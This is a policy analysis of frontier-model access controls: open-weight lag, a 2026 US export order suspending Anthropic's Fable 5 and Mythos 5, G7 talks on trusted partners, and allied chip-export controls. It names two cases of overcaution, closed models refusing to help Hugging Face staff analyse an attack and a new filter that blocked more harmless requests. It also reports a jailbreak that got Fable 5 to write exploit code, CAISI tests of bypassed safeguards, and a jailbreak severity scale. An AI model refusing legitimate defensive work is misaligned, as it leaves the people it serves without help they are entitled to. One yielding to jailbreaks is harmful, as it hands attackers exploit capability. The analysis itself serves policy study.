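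Users can also get around a closed model's restrictions by switching to an open one. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff asked closed frontier models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff finished the analysis on their own servers with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. Here the safeguards hindered the victim, but an attacker refused by a closed model could have switched in the same way.

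Many open models also have weak safeguards to begin with. In a 2025 test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common tricks to bypass safety rules, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

Chip controls still limit what people can do with published weights. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights would take 18 of them. A criminal could rent that many, but a government that wanted to run thousands of copies at once would need a large data centre. But many open models are far smaller and run on one machine.

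### How far open models are behind

If anyone can download an equally capable model a few months later, restricting a closed model delays access to its capabilities by only those months. Epoch AI, CAISI and a British government institute have estimated this lag. The Manhattan Institute reports the British estimate, and National Law Review reports CAISI's two estimates.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
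|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best open and closed models, on an index that combines many benchmarks | About 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | The best open Chinese models and the best closed models, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and a closed American model of similar overall ability | About 6 months |

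Epoch's figure is the best guide to general ability, but the British figure is more useful to a government worried about hacking because it covers tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The British figure was 6 to 10 months in 2025 and has since fallen. CAISI's estimates concern particular models, and others may be closer to the frontier.

CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. GLM-5.2 followed in mid-June, about four months later. The six-month figure may count to the date of the evaluation instead of GLM-5.2's release. These comparisons also start from models that outsiders can test. If a developer keeps a new model to itself for three months, an open equivalent may arrive seven months after the model was finished, even though the measured lag is four.

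### What a few months are worth

Suppose a new model is very good at finding flaws in software. Its developer gives it only to companies that fix such flaws, and an open model of equal ability appears N months later. If defenders need D months to prepare, they are exposed for D − N months, or not at all if N is at least D. If the developer had released the model to everyone on the first day, defenders would have been exposed for all D months.

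With a lag of four months, a bank that can repair its systems in three is ready in time. A hospital that needs a year to replace old equipment is exposed for eight months instead of twelve, and a lag of seven months would cut that to five. The restriction has to start at once to have this effect. If the model has already been on open sale for two months, only N − 2 months of an N-month lag are left.

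The calculation works best for criminals who depend on published models. A foreign government might steal the weights or secretly develop an equivalent model, and it would not disclose when it had done so.

N can also depend on the restriction itself. Anthropic told lawmakers that Alibaba's campaign would help Chinese companies match the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model sooner. If that is right, withholding a model from most customers also deprives rivals of answers to train their own models on, which delays the open equivalent. But companies without approval cannot use the model to defend themselves, and small firms and foreign hospitals are unlikely to be among the first approved.

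### Should governments coordinate open releases?

The argument for coordination is that a single developer can undo everyone else's restraint by publishing a dangerous model. If American developers withhold a model that can help make a virus and a Chinese developer later publishes an equally capable one, the American restraint has only delayed access by the months in between. Few companies can train models near the frontier, so rules in a handful of countries might cover them all. Governments could start with tests for a few severe dangers before publication and leave the great majority of models alone. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, made a related promise in Seoul in 2024.

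Opponents reply that open models give small companies, researchers and poorer countries AI that no foreign government can switch off. BIS gave some of these reasons when it exempted open weights in 2025, and added that publication lets outsiders study a model's risks and work on defences. Leading companies could also use an international test to keep out cheaper competitors. A single country that refused to join could undo the agreement, since its developers' models would be available everywhere.

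The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, wants American developers to release more open models. Under its proposal, developers would get protection from antitrust law to cooperate against distillation and other security threats. In return, they would publish capable open models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. This would give users an alternative to Chinese models, but it would not limit what Chinese developers publish.

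An agreement limited to the most dangerous models looks more realistic than a general one. China promotes open-source AI as part of its foreign policy and would gain little from restricting ordinary models, but it has as much to fear as any other country from a published model that helps terrorists make a virus. The parties would still have to agree on what counts as too dangerous, and on tests that do not reveal knowledge about weapons.

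### Testing whether access limits buy time

The June order allows a rough test of whether limiting access to a model slows copying. Fable returned to general sale on 1 July, while by mid-July only approved American institutions could use Anthropic's Mythos 5. If open models match Mythos on cyber tasks about as quickly as they match Fable on ordinary ones, limiting access probably has little effect. A much longer delay for Mythos would suggest that limiting access slows copying, although Mythos may simply be harder to match.

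Researchers could measure the effect of distillation by training two copies of the same model, one with a stronger model's answers and one without, and comparing the results. They would also need to know how defenders use the time before an open equivalent arrives. If companies with early access fix most of the serious flaws they find in that time, even a four-month delay is useful. If most of the flaws remain, the restriction has mainly delayed the attacks. Records of attacks before and after the release of a capable open model would help show which is happening, if investigators can tell which model the attackers used.

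## Whether allies can count on access to frontier models

A hospital or power company benefits from early access to a model that finds software flaws only if it is on the list of approved users. In 2026, organisations in allied countries learned that the US government could remove them from such a list within hours.

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April, giving about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview to search their own code. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. On 2 June the company announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. It estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*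 repeats a Financial Times list of 14 of the countries, including Canada, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea.

Anthropic was in a hurry because it expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released a stronger model in two versions. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to a few Glasswing partners.

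Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. An administration official gave a slightly different account in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), saying that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos and that the government acted after failing to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. Fable seems the more likely target because it was the version with strong safeguards.

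At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter contained no details of the security concern. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, and it disabled both models for everyone.

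Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that Lutnick gave a general reason, his fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models.

Anthropic answered that the jailbreak gave nobody anything new, because every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order denied a British engineer a capability that a Chinese company already offered. Anthropic was judging its own product, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also said in an open letter that the threat was overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

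### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that a particular export needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a passage in the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and a regulation on items that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries.

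The regulation on military intelligence is an awkward basis for an order that covered every foreigner, including citizens of allies such as Canada. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for that, although the firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear behind the order some factual support.

It is even less clear that a person who uses a model receives an export. If an engineer in Texas shows a controlled chip design to a German colleague, American law treats this as a "deemed export" to Germany, because she has released technology to a foreigner. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release. The essay compares it to sharing compiled software, which the regulations exempt from the deemed-export rule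 even though a skilled person can sometimes turn it back into readable code.

Commerce could reply that the risk of distillation makes access equivalent to a release. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that an individual answer from a model could instead count as controlled technology if somebody needs it to develop a controlled item. But Lutnick's letter put the licence requirement on the models themselves and did not mention particular answers. The order, issued five months before the November rule on rented chips, also departed from the agency's published advice that using software over a network is not an export.

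On 18 June two House members from each party sent Lutnick questions, published in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the statute's consultation and public notice requirements, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and who would decide when to restore access. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew it a week later, so a court may never rule on whether the government can issue such an order again.

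### Why nationality was hard to apply

A website's operator can guess where a user is but has no quick way to learn the user's citizenship. Under the order, Anthropic needed a licence to serve a German engineer in Seattle without US permanent residence, but not to serve an American colleague there. It would have needed a licence to serve the American in Berlin, because the order also covered sending the models abroad.

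Many users never log in to Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points to internal tools, software agents and other systems that pass requests to a model automatically. If an American bank has built Fable into a tool that checks its code, and a programmer in Mumbai submits code to it, the tool forwards the code under the bank's account and Anthropic sees only the bank. The bank could identify its programmers, but it would have to trace every system that calls the model.

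With a few weeks, Anthropic could perhaps have asked its business customers to certify their users, much as chip sellers now question data centres. It could not do that on a Friday evening for a product it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

### What happened to the defenders abroad

The order named Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the older Mythos Preview should have stayed available. *Anthropic's AI Mythos*, from heise online, cites a Bloomberg report that several companies could still use the preview, though the only named companies to confirm this were Cisco and Dragos, both American.

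Others lost out, including ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Outlook Business mentions a participant that learned on the Friday that it "would no longer be given access", which suggests that it had been promised access but did not yet have it. ENISA may have been in the same position. *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reported four days after the order that the EU was still seeking access to Mythos and that no European bank had it.

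So the order probably interrupted less defensive work than its wording suggests. But it kept the newest model from foreign partners just as Anthropic was bringing them in. Anthropic has not explained why some partners lost an older model that the letter did not name.

### "Trusted partners" at Evian

Three days after the order, the leaders of the Group of Seven (G7), seven large and wealthy democracies, met in the French resort of Evian-les-Bains. They discussed a plan to let selected "trusted partners" use advanced American models despite the ban, according to three diplomatic sources in The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models*. One said several delegations had raised wider access with American representatives, mainly Lutnick, around the opening dinner on 15 June. Another said the partners could be countries or companies, so that choice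 was apparently still open. None said which government had proposed the idea.

The White House said that it had "an open line of communication with our allies" and remained committed to dealing with the security concerns about the model, but it did not promise allies access.

Emmanuel Macron, the French president, was more hopeful. According to Japan Today, he expected progress within weeks and argued that Washington had its own reason to widen access, because nobody would buy American AI that could be shut off at any moment. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, appealed to the interests Europe and the United States share, since their banks depend on each other. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the leaders at lunch, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," and said that governments should make the rules.

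In their joint statement of 17 June, the G7 leaders pledged closer coordination on advanced AI. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets. One of the diplomats had said beforehand that there would be no statement on trusted partners.

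Nobody gave an official reason why the leaders did not agree on a scheme, but timing probably explains much of it. The administration hoped to end the ban quickly, and InfoQ (2026) quotes David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, as wanting a fix and Fable's return "as soon as possible". Lutnick had little reason to negotiate exemptions from a ban that might end in a fortnight. The allies also wanted assurance that it would not happen again, which is much harder for a commerce secretary to promise at a dinner than an end to one ban.

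### Lifting the order without restoring access

On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", but they were American. Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, count more than 100 institutions, including major companies and government agencies. The exemption also covered foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government.

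Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests than before. The company promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He gave no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal, as Spencer Fane notes.

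Fable went back on sale worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 returned only to the approved American organisations. Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government about its international partners. The end of the formal control made it less clear how those partners could get access. While the order was in force, a company abroad could have pressed Anthropic to apply for a licence. After 30 June the company still had no access, but there was no longer a published prohibition from which it could be exempted.

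Two months later, the talks at Evian had not changed who could use the newest model. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, no organisation outside the United States had access to it, according to a letter by Henry de Zoete, the director of Britain's AI Security Institute, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* adds that Anthropic was again working with the government to extend access to partners at home and abroad "as soon as possible".

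The delay uses up time that defenders need. If rivals catch up 6 to 12 months after June, as Anthropic expected, a water company that waits until September for a strong model loses a quarter to half of its head start. Partners that kept Mythos Preview lost less, since they could keep searching with the weaker version.

### The request about Britain's institute

Britain's AI Security Institute had a different kind of access because it tests models before release, by voluntary agreement with the developers. It helped test Fable's safeguards before the June launch. Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model it did not get to examine in advance.

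In late September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the president. A British official confirmed the report, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, a senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

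That last claim seems to conflict with de Zoete's letter, in which he wrote that his institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. American testers may already have finished with Astra, or the policy may have been newer than the official implied.

The request was not an order, and a company could in theory have ignored it. But Anthropic had seen in June that an order might follow a refusal. There is no evidence that fear of another order decided the matter, but a developer in that position can feel pressure to comply without receiving a second letter.

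About two weeks later the administration changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that American developers could again share unreleased models with the institute. This is good news for Britain, though it rests on a newspaper report, and a testing programme cannot base its plans on a permission that Washington withdraws in September and restores in October.

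### France's attempt to create a testing group

France, which chaired the G7 in 2026, proposed a permanent G7 group for testing models and sharing incident reports, but could not persuade the United States to agree. On 20 October, France instead issued a presidency summary, which does not need every member's agreement. Further talks are planned for December.

The American position was consistent with President Trump's remarks in September, when he dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". That objection explains little by itself, because a group of seven allies comparing test results falls far short of worldwide regulation. The early access that members would need to test unreleased models may have been harder to accept. Washington had just been rationing such access, and the proposal would give it to several governments at once. An arrangement with Britain alone is easier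 to monitor and to end. In November France turned to the developers with the Paris Call, which the American government did not sign.

### The American security case

The United States has reasons to be careful about giving allies access. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. One stolen account could give a hostile intelligence service months of use before anybody noticed. The FBI can arrest a partner's employee in Ohio who passes on access, but it needs a foreign government's help if the employee is abroad.

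The order may also have responded to a more concrete risk than a jailbreak. A Korean press report, *Claude Fable 5 suspension*, cites the Washington Post as saying that suspected ties between China and a Korean telecoms company with access to Mythos triggered the order. This is second-hand and conflicts with the account in which Amazon's report was the trigger, though officials could have had both worries. Concern about the company would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users Anthropic had chosen individually, because a better filter would not have resolved doubts about one of those users.

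Another argument is speed, because a government that believes a dangerous model is on general sale can't spend 90 days collecting comments. Testing a model at home first also makes some sense. If the model finds a flaw in software that American power plants use, the operators would want to repair it before more people can find it.

These arguments support fast, narrow action against particular users and an American head start of days or weeks. They give much less support to treating every foreigner as the same risk. The government seems to have accepted this by the end of June, when it restored access for foreign employees of approved American organisations. A French engineer could then use Mythos 5 at an approved American bank but not at a French one. Access evidently depended on her employer's jurisdiction rather than her nationality, and jurisdiction may justify that difference for a while.

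### Who counts as trusted

Washington already has several groups of friendly countries, and their memberships differ. The 2025 framework had 18 close partners, Pax Silica has 24 signatories, and the G7 has seven members. Of the 14 countries on the Financial Times list, Switzerland and India were not among the 18 partners. South Korea, where Samsung is based, was one of the 18 and belongs to Pax Silica, but a scheme for G7 members would have left it out.

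If the report about the Korean telecoms company is true, screening by country would not have revealed the problem, because a firm in a trusted country can have an untrustworthy owner or supplier. Somebody has to vet the firm itself. Foreign governments usually know more about their own companies than the Commerce Department does, but they also have an interest in vouching for their national champions.

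### What access attaches to

The trusted partners talks did not settle whether a country or a company would hold the right of access. The June order restricted persons, and the exemption of 26 June gave permission to organisations.

| Holder of access | What somebody has to check | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | The citizenship of every user | Can exclude a particular individual | Unworkable for automated tools and shared accounts |
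| Organisation | Ownership, security and staff | The employer knows its own users | Slow, and favours large companies |
| State | Its laws, vetting and enforcement | Covers thousands of organisations at once | One quarrel between governments can cut off all of them |

Granting access organisation by organisation is the most practical start, and Glasswing already worked that way, but it becomes difficult as numbers grow. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need advanced cyber tools. If American officials spent one working day on each of 200,000 applicants, vetting them would take about 900 person-years. Partner governments would therefore have to do most of the vetting under agreed rules, with American spot checks.

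### Who answers for misuse

Suppose a trusted hospital group in Spain gets access to an Anthropic model, a contractor copies its login details, and a criminal uses the model to attack an American insurer. The insurer might sue the hospital group or Anthropic, and American prosecutors might ask whether Anthropic broke its licence. None of the reports from Evian mention liability.

A developer that expects to bear all the risk will serve only large, well-known customers, and the small hospitals that most need help will get none. A workable rule might protect the developer if it carried out the agreed checks and cut off the account promptly. The partner would be responsible for its own security, and its government would promise to investigate and prosecute. Such a rule would require records of who asked the model what. Anthropic keeps data from Fable's customers for 30 days, partly to detect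 jailbreaks, but that is a short time if a theft takes months to discover.

### Whether the supplier may withdraw access

The United States will inevitably keep some right to withdraw access. No American government would agree to keep serving a partner it believed Chinese intelligence had penetrated, and no sensible ally would ask it to. But an unlimited right to withdraw makes it hard for allies to rely on that access.

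An invented example shows what this costs. A European bank would spend €2 million to build its defences around an American model, which would then save it €200,000 a month. If the model disappeared without warning, the disruption would cost €1 million. With a constant chance r of losing access in any month, the bank can expect about 1/r months of use, so the project pays only if

€200,000 / r > €2,000,000 + €1,000,000

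The bank therefore needs to expect at least 15 months of access, which means a monthly risk below about 6.7%. If it got enough notice to switch to another model without disruption, it would avoid the extra €1 million. It would then need only 10 months of access and could accept a monthly risk of up to 10%. Notice makes access more valuable even if Washington withdraws access just as often.

Contracts can provide some assurance of access. Spencer Fane advises customers to demand notice of government action, help moving to another model, and proof that a substitute works. But Anthropic can promise only what Commerce allows it to deliver, and the 12 June letter left no time for notice. A partner can fall back on domestic computing power and open-weight models, though for cyber defence the fallback would be months behind.

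### What the recipient gives in return

Washington has asked for different things in the past. The 2025 framework offered more chips to governments that aligned their export controls with American ones, and the Emirates promised investment. For model access, security would be the natural condition. A partner could screen staff who have access to the model, keep it away from Chinese-made equipment, and report any break-in within a day.

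Partners can also contribute knowledge. Britain's institute finds weaknesses that the developer and American testers may have missed, and the Glasswing partners find flaws in software that Americans also use. The September request therefore seems to have drawbacks for the United States as well.

In June Anthropic promised to take part in an American government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. A German grid operator that searches its code with Mythos might reasonably ask whether American agencies would learn about its weak points before it had fixed them. Anthropic has not published rules for this. An access agreement would need to settle who sees a partner's findings and forbid their use for spying, though intelligence services rarely promise that in public.

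### Terms that would make a promise credible

An ally would not believe a promise from Washington never to cut off access to frontier models. A promise limiting how and when it may do so is easier to believe, because the government can keep it even in an emergency.

The agreement would first need a test for what counts as an emergency. Anthropic and several large technology companies are drafting a scale that rates jailbreaks on four criteria: how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on added ability because weaker models could do the same. Companies should not score jailbreaks of their own models. American and British government testers could score them together, and access would continue if a jailbreak scored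 below an agreed threshold.

If one account looks suspicious, the developer should also close only that account, and a whole organisation or country should lose access only if the problem is that wide. The government could still act within an hour, but the suspension would lapse after, say, 14 days unless officials renewed it with written reasons that the partner's government could see and contest. In June, this rule would have forced Commerce to justify its controls four days before it lifted them. During a suspension, partners would keep the previous version of the model, as some Glasswing companies did by luck.

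The legal form matters because a government can easily replace one letter with another. A published regulation is harder to change, and an act of Congress harder still, but a regulation gives allies little assurance once the agency announces that it won't enforce it, as happened with the 2025 framework. A promise is also more believable if the government would lose something by breaking it, so an ally might make its own commitments on export controls or investment conditional on continued access.

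The strongest guarantee of access would be a copy of the model's weights in the ally's own secure data centre. The US government could not switch that copy off remotely, but spies would have one more place to steal the model from, and American officials would be right to worry about that. They would almost certainly refuse to share the newest version. They might agree to share a model a generation old, whose abilities rivals already have, which would at least keep a foreign hospital's cyber defences running while the two governments argued about the new one.

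## Whether the states that must cooperate have reason to

An ally could tighten its export controls in return for dependable access to American models, but its companies would lose sales. Countries that keep selling would also get the security benefit of those controls. Whether a coalition forms therefore depends on what each member would lose by joining, and on what Washington can offer or threaten to make joining worthwhile.

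### An invented example with four hosts

Suppose four host countries each earn $3 billion a year by renting chips to restricted customers, and each values the security gain from joining a control on those rentals at $0.5 billion a year. A country that joins alone is $2.5 billion a year worse off, so it stays out unless somebody pays it at least that much or threatens a penalty at least as large.

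The customers a country turns away when it joins can go to the other three countries. If those three have room, each now earns $4 billion, so the next country to join will want more.

| Order of joining | Trade given up ($ billion a year) | Payment needed ($ billion a year) |
|---|---:|---:|
| First | 3 | 2.5 |
| Second | 4 | 3.5 |
| Third | 6 | 5.5 |
| Fourth | 12 | 11.5 |

Paying countries to join one at a time costs $23 billion a year, nearly twice the value of the trade. The restricted customers lose nothing until the fourth country joins, so the $11.5 billion paid to the first three achieves no reduction before then.

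An agreement that takes effect only when all four countries have signed would cost less, $10 billion, because a country that refuses would keep its present $3 billion instead of gaining everyone's trade. But any of the four can still hold out for more, because the others need its signature. Real hosts also have limited land and electricity, so the last country outside the agreement may be unable to take all the business.

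Now suppose the chips are American, and each host earns another $5 billion a year from ordinary customers who need the same chips. Washington threatens to stop supplying any host that stays out. A country that joins has $5.5 billion, counting the security gain. One that stays out while the others do too has $8 billion if Washington does nothing and, once its chips are obsolete, nothing if Washington acts. If it puts the probability of a cut-off at p, joining is better when

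5.5 > (1 − p) × 8

That requires p to be above about 31%. The last country outside has $17 billion to protect, so it gives in only if p is above about 68%. A believable threat can therefore replace the payments entirely, but one that persuades the first country may not be believable enough to persuade the last.

Nvidia would lose customers if it carried out the threat. But it now has more orders than chips and can sell the chips elsewhere, so the threat is easier to believe than it would be in a glut.

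### Dutch and Japanese equipment controls

The Netherlands joined an American restriction before it had any general rule of its own. In 2019, under heavy American pressure, it blocked ASML's first sale of an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Chinese chipmakers turned to deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that can still produce advanced chips if the factory exposes each wafer several times.

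Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands followed on 1 September with a licence requirement for the more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, and its trade minister said she had acted "on national security grounds" (Government of the Netherlands, *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2023).

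ASML's trade with China grew, whereas the first country to join in the invented example loses the trade it restricts. According to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, Chinese firms accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024. The Dutch rule did not cover many DUV machines, and Chinese buyers had good reason to stock up before the next rule.

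The next rule came on 7 September 2024 and covered two more DUV models. ASML called it a technical change and expected no effect on its finances, according to The Jordan Times. BIS had claimed authority over those two models since October 2023, so the Dutch rule meant only that ASML would apply for a licence to The Hague instead of Washington. The Netherlands regained control of the licensing decision and gave up little trade. In December 2024 BIS extended its foreign direct product rule to many foreign-made tools but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, another reward for having national controls. The Dutch added a few more technologies to their controls in January 2025.

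Servicing is still in dispute. American toolmakers are barred from maintaining equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but ASML and Tokyo Electron are not, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. The article estimates that servicing in China provides as much as 25% of a toolmaker's income. In August 2024, the Dutch government was reportedly considering a ban on maintenance and spare parts, according to TrendForce's *Netherlands Expands Export Control over ASML's Two DUV Machines* (2024), but the rule it issued the next month dealt with exports of machines.

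Experts disagree about how much a servicing ban would achieve. Some quoted by ChinaTalk think the tools would stop working within a year. ChinaTalk doubts this, because ASML and Tokyo Electron's engineers in China are mostly local, and the factories could hire them. Spare parts such as lasers would be harder to replace, although a Beijing company makes light sources that might work as substitutes.

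### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026 to close these gaps by setting a deadline for allies. The Senate version gives allied governments 150 days to adopt comparable controls, and the administration can add up to 90 more, according to Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*. The version before the House Foreign Affairs Committee allows 240 days and one extension of up to 60. If an ally has not matched the American controls by the deadline, the bill requires the Commerce Department to extend them to the tools of that ally's companies.

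The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) would also allow Washington to lift the imposed controls once an ally has equivalent ones, and would require it to restore them within 60 days if it finds that the ally has materially weakened its own. Officials would have to report what additional incentives allies would need, but the text offers none. According to ChinaTalk, the act would make American equipment controls "almost immutable", though the House version would expire after five years.

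The bill was not yet law in early December 2026, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Earlier drafts would have stopped toolmakers from servicing restricted machines in China. The negotiators had softened this to a requirement for American permission.

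The Dutch government is trying to stop the bill, as foreign minister Tom Berendsen told reporters on 25 November during a visit to Beijing. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament in June that the government shared its partners' security concerns but preferred to judge each licence application separately. More recently he said that "The US is not the boss of Veldhoven", the town where ASML has its headquarters. The European Commission also wants Congress to drop the bill.

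IO+ estimates that ASML could lose up to $9 billion a year in total sales, with $1 billion to $1.5 billion at risk from servicing alone. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15%, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). That would be nearly €5 billion of ASML's 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, so he was probably including lost machine sales as well as service contracts.

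Supporters of the bill think such figures overstate the loss. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, told a Dutch newspaper that Beijing would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push the company out. If he is right, ASML is giving up only a few years of sales. The broker Bernstein estimates that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has already risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. But critics of the bill cite the same trend as a reason to keep selling, since losing access would push Chinese factories towards domestic tools even faster.

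The number of machines does matter for AI. Industry insiders told Hindustan Times that when Chinese factories make advanced chips with older tools, about 40% of the chips on a wafer work, compared with the usual 80%. A factory therefore needs twice as many wafers for the same output. By one estimate, China now has at least 340 DUV machines, more than double the number at the end of 2023. But most DUV machines also make ordinary chips for cars and electronics, so buyers of those chips would share the cost of a ban.

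Washington's threat against ASML has limits. The US government could fine the company or restrict its access to American components, but cutting it off completely would hurt the American industry that the controls are supposed to protect, because TSMC needs ASML's machines to make Nvidia's chips. The Dutch government probably knows this, so it may consider fines likely and a complete cut-off a bluff.

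### Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia and Singapore have no comparable hold over the United States, and their data centres depend on American chips. On 14 July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country. Ten days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that Washington was drafting chip restrictions for Malaysia and Thailand. The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments* describes the permit rule as effectively making Malaysia an extension of the American controls.

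That goes too far, because the permit covered chips leaving Malaysia, while a Chinese customer renting them in Johor moves only data. The permit reduced Malaysia's transit trade somewhat but did not affect the more valuable rental business. In November 2026 the trade minister said data centres would also have to disclose how many GPUs they import and how much power they use, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Officials could use the two figures together to tell whether imported chips are still running in the building they were meant for.

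Singapore has relied on investigations. Its police and customs service began looking into several companies, including Megaspeed, in February 2025, four months before the site visit with BIS agents. Singapore also complained that it received only limited help from Washington in the case. If American agencies held evidence they did not share, Singapore was doing the work of enforcement without one of the benefits a partner might expect.

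Singapore was conciliatory after the November rule, and as a small country seeking an exemption, it had reason to be. On 17 November, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to facilitate American checks on companies there. He also said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, though it acts against firms that use the country to evade them, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. The same day, Josephine Teo, the digital minister, met the head of BIS. Her ministry reported that both sides acknowledged a "strong track record of cooperation", which is hard to reconcile with the earlier complaint.

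Wong seemed less worried about trade passing through Singapore than about chips for its own companies. He said that the vast majority of advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. Losing some of these recorded sales would matter less than local firms losing access to chips. In the invented example, Singapore has little of the $3 billion at stake and much of the $5 billion, so a threat to its own supply works well.

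Malaysia has more to lose, having approved about $95 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to The Standard's *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data center boom, shares slump* (2026). Two Malaysian data-centre suppliers lost nearly a fifth of their market value the day after the announcement. Even so, the trade minister told operators to comply, but admitted he did not know how the rule would affect their financing.

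The uncertainty itself delays projects. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, expected "delays of months" for new projects with Chinese links, because lenders wait until they know when chips will arrive. Ryan Fedasiuk, in his interview with Hindustan Times, thought the burden could be as light as collecting basic customer information. These are different burdens, since an operator can probably check its customers in days but cannot speed up the American licence.

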